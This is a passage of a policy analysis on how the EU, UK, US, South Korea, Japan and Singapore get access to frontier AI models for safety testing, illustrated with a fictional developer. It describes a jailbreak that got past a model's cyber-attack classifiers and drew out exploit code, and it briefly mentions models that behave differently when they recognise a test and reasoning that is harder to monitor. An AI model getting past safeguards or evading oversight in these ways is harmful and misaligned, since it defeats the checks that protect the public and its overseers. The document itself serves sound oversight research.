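As an example of candour, she cites OpenAI's published safety report on its model GPT-6 Astra, which disclosed that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. By November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure may not have prompted those questions, but a company's lawyers could easily conclude that admitting a problem leads to questions from regulators.

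An example with invented numbers illustrates these incentives. Suppose that Norvane, the fictional developer, finds a weakness in its safeguards against cyber-attacks. If it describes the weakness fully, there is a 30% chance that the Commission orders changes costing €100 million, an expected cost of €30 million. If it sends a less detailed report, the chance falls to 10% and the expected cost to €10 million. Norvane therefore saves €20 million on average by disclosing less. If it told an institute instead, it would face no such order and might get help fixing the weakness.

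Outsiders can't easily check whether real developers behave like this, because they don't see the full model reports. The argument makes sense, but so far it is based on incentives, not on a comparison of what a developer told the AI Office with what it told an institute about the same model.

### What a legal duty changes

Norvane's calculation leaves out the penalty for hiding the weakness. The Code is voluntary, so a thin model report may not be punishable in itself, but a developer can be penalized for answering a formal request for information incompletely.

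Suppose the AI Office sends Norvane such a request and the company again leaves out the weakness. If the Commission discovers this, it imposes a fine of €200 million, a third of the maximum for a company of Norvane's size. The expected cost of hiding the weakness is now €10 million plus the chance of discovery times €200 million. At a 10% chance, it is €30 million, the same as for the candid report. At 20%, it is €50 million, so the candid report would be cheaper.

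Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer that discloses a problem and delays its release to fix it may lose customers to a rival that kept quiet. The AI Act's disclosure duties apply to Meta, which did not sign the Code, as much as to any signatory, so no developer of a systemic-risk model can gain an advantage by lawfully withholding information.

Much depends on how likely the AI Office is to discover an omission. It can run its own tests on the model, and outside evaluators may send it details of the access they received. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission has also set up a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. Employees and business customers may know about problems that a report leaves out.

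But the AI Office has few people to follow up on what it hears. In July 2026 its safety team had 38 staff and its compliance team 34 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. On Norvane's figures, this would encourage honesty as much as larger fines, since doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect as doubling the fine.

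Even a well-staffed regulator would have trouble getting information it doesn't know to ask for. An engineer may suspect that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test but never write this down, so a request for documents wouldn't reveal it. A developer that fears bad results might also avoid looking for them. To prevent this, the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but officials may struggle to prove that a company should have looked harder. A developer might share an engineer's suspicion with testers it trusts, but it can also refuse them access. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic gave UK AISI no access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release.

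## Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom and the United States

UK AISI and CAISI can test a model before its release only if the developer lets them. The developer and the agency agree in advance on what the agency will receive and what it may do with the results. Developers and the US government have made such agreements twice, once under President Biden and once under President Trump.

### The agreements

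The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release and work with both companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. NIST didn't explain how long testers would have a model or what makes one major, so a company could keep to its memorandum and still decide that a modest update didn't count.

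In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The purpose of the tests had narrowed since 2024, when NIST hoped to advance "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI across a range of risks. Its 2026 announcement concentrates on national security and on how American AI compares with other countries' AI. The risks that testers look for can therefore change with the government, even if the companies and models stay the same.

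Axios noted that the new agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. The companies had presumably started negotiating before those reports, but they may well have preferred a voluntary agreement to a licence.

UK AISI had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by February 2026. It has also worked closely with its American counterpart. In 2024 the US institute planned to consult UK AISI on the safety improvements it would suggest to the two companies.

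### How a test works

A thorough test requires the developer to supply more than the product its customers will get. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure the models' capabilities directly. UK AISI has published Inspect, a software platform on which companies and academics can run standardised safety tests, so a developer can repeat some of this testing itself.

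Some tests require knowledge that only governments have. For example, testers may have to compare a model's answers with secret information to find out whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the US government. Few private evaluators could offer anything similar, so a developer may want these tests for its own benefit.

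Neither NIST announcement gives the testers a fixed period. A presidential order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of early access for the most capable models. The EU's Code of Practice suggests a similar period for most outside evaluations, but as a minimum rather than a maximum.

Testers then tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. In NIST's words, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". UK AISI has reportedly found several serious weaknesses in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. A private report works well in a case like this because the developer can fix the problem in time without criminals learning of it.

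The public may not learn of it either. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. A detailed report on one of those would reveal an unannounced product. It is unclear from NIST's announcements who has the final say over publication, but either side can prevent it. The developer can insist on nondisclosure terms, and the government can classify the results or not publish them. The government reportedly told CAISI to withhold results for a time in June 2026.

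### A weakness in Claude Fable 5

Unusually detailed public information is available about one safeguard weakness in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, most of it from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon found the weakness after the model's release, and CAISI tested the repair.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. The company's main worry was that people would use the model for cyber-attacks, so it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block the model from answering if a request or answer looks dangerous.

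If a classifier blocks only clearly harmful requests, an attacker can disguise a harmful request as a borderline one. Anthropic therefore had the classifiers also block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should then still get help only with harmless requests. But the margin also means programmers sometimes can't get help with ordinary security work.

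The Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June.

Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with less capable models, which is a sensible test because a jailbreak matters most if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Several weaker models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, inside the safety margin.

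However, the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. If weaker models can do those tasks, the report doesn't prove that Fable 5 is unusually dangerous, but it doesn't rule that out, since a determined attacker might use the same technique on harder tasks. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to find the weakness minor, because it couldn't sell the model until the government was satisfied.

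Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An attacker who repeats the same prompt often enough might still get an answer, but Anthropic says such answers aren't detailed enough to help in an attack. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one.

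CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agree that these are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures for CAISI's tests. The 99% is Anthropic's own number and applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the safeguards would work against a new technique.

Neither developers nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

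- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first of these, given what weaker models could do. The government evidently took it more seriously than that, at least at first. With a shared scale, a company could at least predict which findings would lead a government to act.

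### No right to test

CAISI could not have ordered Anthropic to repair Fable 5, because its agreements give it no power to delay a release or withdraw a model. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, had to use export law instead. A tester who finds a serious weakness the day before a launch can warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer can still release the model.

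A developer can also limit a test in advance. It might offer a model for tests of cyber-attacks but not of loss of control, or withhold the model's intermediate reasoning. The institute can refuse such terms, but it may then get no access. Even a developer that has cooperated for years can withhold a model entirely. Anthropic reportedly did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. UK AISI can have good relations with the industry in general and still miss one of the most capable models.

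Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that some analysts worry the institutes' closeness to industry affects their impartiality. An institute that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. The available evidence doesn't show that either institute has softened a finding, but outsiders would have trouble detecting this because they don't see the private reports.

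The British government once planned to back UK AISI's access with a law. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. By late 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill.

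Such a law could have given UK AISI a right to test without turning it into a regulator like the AI Office, since Parliament could have left enforcement to another body. It would also have dealt with the Mythos 5.1 problem, at least for models that a developer wants to sell in Britain. But a legal right to test a model doesn't secure the help and informal advice from the developer's engineers that make a test more useful, and the government may have feared losing those. It may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with American companies or the US government.

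### The American order of June 2026

The United States has no such law either, but on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets out how early access should work. The order's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the government and developers share a model in stages.

First, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides whether a model's abilities in cyber-attack and defence make it a "covered frontier model". The agencies develop the tests and the threshold in secret, and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can ask about a model it is still working on.

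The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order sets no time limit for the partners' stage, so the public may have to wait much longer than 30 days. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of government access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

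CAISI has a smaller role in the framework than its agreements might suggest. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and they consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among others. The order also concentrates on cyber-attacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might not count as a covered frontier model, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreement.

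The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit for releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", but describes the classified tests and the review period as the administration's first direct involvement in pre-release evaluation.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, and Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. They presented it to the leading companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration does not plan to publish it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would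 know the details.

A company outside that group must decide whether to take part without having seen the terms. On 9 September a coalition of civil-society organisations asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay secret, but argue that secrecy about the rest favours the largest companies. They also warn that early access brings the power to deny a model to the public. The signatories include the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, so the complaint isn't confined to the administration's usual opponents.

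The framework has another large gap. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "State-of-the-art" has no clear definition. Once an open model is released, users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't take it back, so testing before release is arguably more valuable for open models than for closed ones. The AI Act covers open models that pose systemic risk.

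### How voluntary is it?

American companies can legally refuse a test, but the government has other ways to penalize them for refusing. The case of Fable 5 gave developers an idea of how severe those penalties can be.

Kahn (2026) reported that the export controls of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including, according to DW, those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and had to comply at once, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and the government would lift the controls. On 26 June the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. The original controls had affected the NSA, according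 to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), which suggests that officials had acted in haste.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The same day, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to help the testers, provide computing power for their research and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

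The timing supports the view that the government extracted these promises, but Anthropic may already have been planning to make some of them. It describes them partly as a continuation of nearly two years of voluntary testing and says it had worked with officials on the June order for ten weeks. Still, Anthropic had just had its best products switched off, which left it in a poor position to bargain over the terms of a test.

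Besides pressuring Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. Such a request is hard to refuse because the government can impose export controls.

In this example, the fictional developer Norvane appears again, now as an American company. It plans to give a new model to trusted partners on 1 October, so it lets the government test it from 1 September. On 28 September the testers find a serious weakness. Norvane needs no permit and can still go ahead on 1 October, but the Commerce Department could impose export controls a few days later, and Norvane might lose weeks of sales worldwide. It would probably delay the model and fix the weakness. Refusing the test would have kept the government from learning of the weakness for a while, but an outside researcher could still have reported it later, as Amazon's did with Fable 5.

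Government purchasing adds a milder incentive. The June order directs officials to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as hospitals and utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It doesn't make testing a condition of any contract. But the agencies that test a model may also buy it, and a developer that wants their business would be reluctant to refuse to let them test it.

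American testing is therefore voluntary in law but much less so in practice, at least for the few companies with the most capable closed models. It still differs from the AI Act in how much warning developers get. The Commission has to give a developer time to reply before it imposes a fine, whereas Anthropic had to comply with the export controls on the evening they arrived. Developers may fear such controls more than a fine, but they can't easily tell what they have to do to avoid them. Anthropic has called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models, and for a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases.

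The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not provide that process. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it adds no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

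Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves.

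The outside check could still be useful, particularly for Meta and Nvidia, which had no known CAISI agreements in May 2026. But under the accord the evaluators report to the company's own board, so the government may hear of a failed test only if the company chooses to tell it. The Code of Practice, by contrast, has signatories pass such evaluators' reports to the AI Office where confidentiality agreements allow.

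## Institutes and AI laws in Japan, Singapore and South Korea

South Korea, Japan and Singapore each have an AI safety institute that, like UK AISI, can't fine developers. South Korea's AI law has binding duties and fines, Japan's has no penalties, and Singapore relies on voluntary testing frameworks. South Korea is the closest comparison with the EU, because one ministry both oversees the institute and enforces the law.

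### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it, like the EU's rules for high-risk systems, concerns particular uses of AI. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act as first passed, lists medical devices, loan assessments and nuclear facilities among the "high-impact" uses.

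Article 32 deals with the largest AI systems, whatever people use them for. Companies must set up a plan to manage risks over the system's life cycle, document it and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea who is responsible for submitting these results, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

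The duty applies above a threshold of computing power, which the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission but, under the draft, would not have to submit safety results to the Korean ministry. Under the draft, coverage also depends on technological progress and the level of risk, so a system above the threshold may not automatically be covered.

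ITIF considers the threshold crude and the reporting duties too procedural. It proposes letting the institute test systems after their release. Such tests would come too late for changes before launch, whereas the ministry could at least learn from the reports how a developer handled risks during training.

### Small fines and a long grace period

The Act's fines go up to 30 million won, Park (2026) reports, which is less than €20,000, whereas the Commission could fine Norvane, the fictional developer, up to €600 million. Companies risk a Korean fine if they fail to appoint a representative, violate a corrective order or refuse a government inspection, among other things, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

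For a large developer, the order would probably matter much more than the fine. The minister can open an investigation after learning of a suspected breach of the safety duties or receiving a complaint. The draft decree lets the ministry skip an investigation if it already has enough evidence or if someone complained for an improper purpose.

The ministry isn't using most of these powers yet. It is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except for serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* describes a grace period of several years and quotes official documents that compare its effect to "a regulatory moratorium". The ministry has also begun an early review of the Act, as MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel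 for AI Basic Act changes* reported, so the duties could change before any developer pays a fine.

The AI Act set an end date for the EU's year without enforcement, but the Korean ministry decides how long to delay enforcement and can make an exception when someone is hurt. Developers therefore can't assume that their disclosures will have no consequences during the Korean grace period.

### The Korean institute and its ministry

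The Korean institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body. It existed before the AI Basic Act gave it a legal basis, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Article 12 of the Act places it under the Ministry of Science and ICT and tasks it with analysing risks, developing standards and techniques for safety evaluations, and cooperating with other countries.

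The institute evaluates AI systems and researches ways to make them safer. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy*, it also offers a consulting service, works on national security risks and contributes to government policy. *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, by 최, 송 and colleagues at the institute, translates the EU's Code of Practice into Korean and explains it. A Korean company could therefore learn from its own country's institute what the AI Office will expect of it.

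If Norvane asks the institute for advice on a weakness in its safeguards, a report from the institute could presumably lead to an investigation, because the ministry above the institute can investigate when it becomes aware of a suspected breach. Probably nothing in the law prevents this. The contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows no separate article on a firewall between the two, though another article or a decree could include a confidentiality rule. The list does include an article on delegating authority and entrusting tasks to others, so the ministry may be able to give the institute some of the ministry's own work under the Act, which would bring the institute's scientists closer to enforcement.

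The ministry also makes voluntary agreements with the companies it supervises. In June 2026 it signed one with Anthropic, according to HeadTopics' *미국 앤트로픽과 한국 정부 업무협약 체결* (2026). The two sides agreed to evaluate models in Korean for safety and potential misuse, have testers attack AI agents to find weaknesses, and quickly share information on software vulnerabilities. The ministry already had cooperation arrangements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia.

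These terms would let Korean testers look for problems that English-language tests miss. HeadTopics' account does not mention access to models before their release. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *앤트로픽, AI 보안모델 '미토스' 접속기관 확대* reports that another agency under the ministry, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, joined the restricted group with access to Anthropic's Mythos model that month. But that programme is meant to help organisations find flaws in their own software, not to judge whether the model is safe to release.

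The agreement with Anthropic suggests that a developer will cooperate voluntarily with a ministry that has the power to fine it. This is encouraging for the AI Office, but it is weak evidence about how developers would treat the Commission, because the ministry's fines are negligible and, for now, mostly suspended. A developer might be as open with the Korean ministry as with UK AISI and still be guarded with the Commission. South Korea will be a better test once the grace period ends, especially if the ministry issues a corrective order based on something a developer told the institute.

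### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Safety Institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that supports the country's IT sector. It develops evaluation methods, standards and guidance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The institute's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), groups its main activities under similar headings, along with international cooperation and work with industry.

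Much of this work helps other people test AI. A company can use a published evaluation guide without showing the government anything, so the institute can be useful even if no developer gives it an unreleased model. It is unclear from these descriptions whether any developer does so.

Japan passed its AI law in 2025, mainly to promote AI research and use. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* notes that the law has no monetary penalties. The law created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister and is led by the prime minister. In December 2025 the headquarters issued guidelines for developing and using AI responsibly. Clifford Chance (2026) describes these as voluntary and risk-based.

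Companies that use AI must still cooperate with measures that the national and local governments take under the law. If a company doesn't, the government can issue guidance and advice under Article 16 and may publish the company's name if it thinks it necessary, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The government can't fine the company or take its product off the market under this law.

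Japanese ministries have long used non-binding guidance of this kind, and companies usually follow it, partly because they will have to deal with the same officials again. They also have reason to avoid bad publicity, since a bank that buys AI services may well hesitate to sign a contract with a supplier the government has just criticised by name.

Publicly naming a developer would probably work less well if it is happy to defend its refusal in public, as Meta was when it declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The developer could argue that the government was overreaching, and might win some sympathy. The government would also find it harder to explain to the public what the developer did wrong, because it would not have seen the information it wanted.

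The law is also vague on when the government can do this. Clifford Chance (2025) wrote, when the law was still a bill, that its abstract language left unclear how much authority the government would have over companies. The firm linked the "name and shame" approach to developers and users who infringe citizens' rights, while Chambers links it more broadly to companies that violate their obligations under the law.

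The difference matters for testing. If the Japanese institute asks Norvane for an unreleased model and Norvane refuses, nobody's rights have been infringed yet, so on the narrower view the government may have no grounds to name the company. On the broader view it might have grounds, but only if the duty to cooperate includes handing over a model for tests. The government could avoid this argument by asking again and offering better terms, much as UK AISI would.

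### Singapore's voluntary testing

Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. It works alongside the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry. Singapore has no general AI law like the EU's or South Korea's. Instead, IMDA and its partners give companies voluntary frameworks and software, such as AI Verify, for testing their own systems.

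Singapore's testing programmes focus on problems that appear when people use AI in Asia. In late 2024 IMDA had participants from nine Asian countries try to get biased answers from four language models, in English and in regional languages. The models' answers showed stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and nationality, and more of the successful attempts were in regional languages than in English. A model that passes a test in English may fail the same test in Thai or Malay.

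A pilot programme in 2025 paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The testers found that ready-made test data rarely suited a particular product, so they often had to write new test cases with experts in the field. For example, a hospital's summarising tool might score well on a general benchmark but still leave out a patient's drug allergy.

Neither programme required a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Singapore can learn a good deal without the access that the AI Office can compel and UK AISI negotiates for, because it asks different questions. A test for cultural bias works on a model that anyone can buy, and publishing the results does little harm. Testing such a model would be much less useful for finding out whether a model without its safeguards could help someone make a biological weapon.

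### The AI Office's arrangements

The EU and Singapore agreed an administrative arrangement on AI safety on 20 November 2024. Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, and Joseph Leong, the most senior civil servant in Singapore's digital ministry, signed it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and the European Union agree to strengthen collaboration on AI safety*. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Singapore-EU declaration to strengthen collaboration on AI safety* lists the AI Office, IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre as participants.

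The arrangement covers the following, as Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) summarises it:

- exchanges of information and best practices;
- joint tests and evaluations of general-purpose AI models;
- tools and benchmarks for evaluations;
- work on standards;
- research on safe and trustworthy AI;
- discussion of trends and future developments in AI.

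The two sides can add other topics later. Singapore had signed a memorandum on AI safety with the United Kingdom only two weeks earlier, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New Singapore-UK Agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance* (2024) describes. Singapore evidently saw no problem working with both an institute and an enforcer. The Commission's notice, reproduced in *Executive Vice-President Vestager on mission to Singapore*, openly described the EU's side as the services "responsible for the enforcement of the AI Act".

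"Exchanges of information" could range from a slide deck on testing methods to a developer's unpublished results. The summary does not mention confidential information. An administrative arrangement is an agreement between departments and can't override the AI Act, so the Act's confidentiality rules would still limit what the AI Office could send to Singapore. Singapore's testers may also be limited in what they can share if they have signed nondisclosure agreements with developers.

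The two sides can do much of the listed work without exchanging secrets. For example, the AI Office could run a bias test that Singapore wrote in Malay on a released model and compare results. The two sides could also develop a benchmark together and each run it on models the other can't access, as long as the scores don't reveal anything confidential. This would arguably be the most useful kind of cooperation for the AI Office, because its staff can't test models well in every language.

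The public follow-up has been mostly diplomatic. *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting*, published by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), calls the arrangement "an important step". MDDI's *European Union-Singapore Digital Partnership enters new phase with refreshed priorities* reaffirms both sides' commitment to implementing it. These statements show continued interest, but a published joint evaluation of a particular model would be much better evidence that the arrangement works.

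The EU has had broader digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea since 2022, covering AI and subjects such as computer chips, data and telecoms networks. These are political frameworks, so they can't by themselves authorise the AI Office to share a developer's secrets with either government. South Korea would arguably be the most natural partner for such an exchange, because its ministry will also hold safety documents that developers had to submit by law. The two regulators might then notice if a developer had described the same model's risks differently to each.

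## Who was allowed to test Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the company has given them only to approved organisations. UK AISI tested the first version in April 2026. No EU body was known to be testing any version until September. The first was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than the AI Office. ENISA can't fine AI developers or order them to change a model.

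Press accounts often confuse the versions. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, then released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

| Version | UK AISI | ENISA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Tested it and published results in April | Received an offer of access in late May | Had no access as of 6 May |
| Mythos 5 | Published findings on its behaviour | Was testing it by 10 September | No access announced |
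| Mythos 5.1 | Had no access before release | Had no access as of 10 September | No access announced |

### The British tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it feared large-scale cyber-attacks. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. UK AISI evaluated the model before its launch, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. On 1 June the British government was still the only known body outside the United States with access.

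AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

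The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but not that it could attack a well-defended bank. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that network, so the failure doesn't reveal much about its skill with industrial equipment. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

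Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI had already acted on these findings. In its report, AISI urged organisations to install security updates and control who can use their systems. In May, it also used the results to check its February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than that trend.

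### How ENISA got access

Officials elsewhere in Europe had much less access to the model. In April, POLITICO spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it.

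PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reported that Commission officials met Anthropic on 15 April. By 4 May, the company had briefed them on the model's cyber capabilities and risks (Brice and Strupczewski, 2026). Officials who get only a briefing depend on what the developer found and chose to tell them.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to call for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing that month, citing short notice. At the end of May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask for access to the model, a trip that Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had reported in advance.

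Anthropic then offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA spokesperson said the two sides were still working out the conditions, although some headlines treated the matter as settled. Anthropic released Mythos 5 during the negotiations, and three days later the US government barred foreigners from using it.

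On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, credited "our constructive engagement with Anthropic". He also said that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

ENISA, which doesn't regulate AI models, got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* wrongly presents the testing as an early example of the AI Act being applied. It claims that Article 55 lets regulators examine systemic-risk models, but Article 55 sets out duties for developers. The Next Web correctly notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing. If the safeguards are on, they may hide much of what the model can do.

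By October, ENISA had extended its testing to models from the French company Mistral and was examining how well they could find, repair and exploit vulnerabilities, according to the Portuguese news site ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

### What the AI Office received

On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). She still referred to "our analysis of the model", which the office presumably based on briefings and published documents. The Commission's announcement in September mentioned access only for ENISA. The AI Office may have received access confidentially since May, but there is no public evidence of it.

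Neither side has confirmed that the AI Office received a model report on any version of Mythos. Anthropic may not have had to submit one for Mythos Preview, because the report is due only when a model reaches the market. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. In April, Regnier pointed out that the Code still obliged Anthropic to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission*, 2026). But that obligation doesn't require Anthropic to send the results to Brussels before release.

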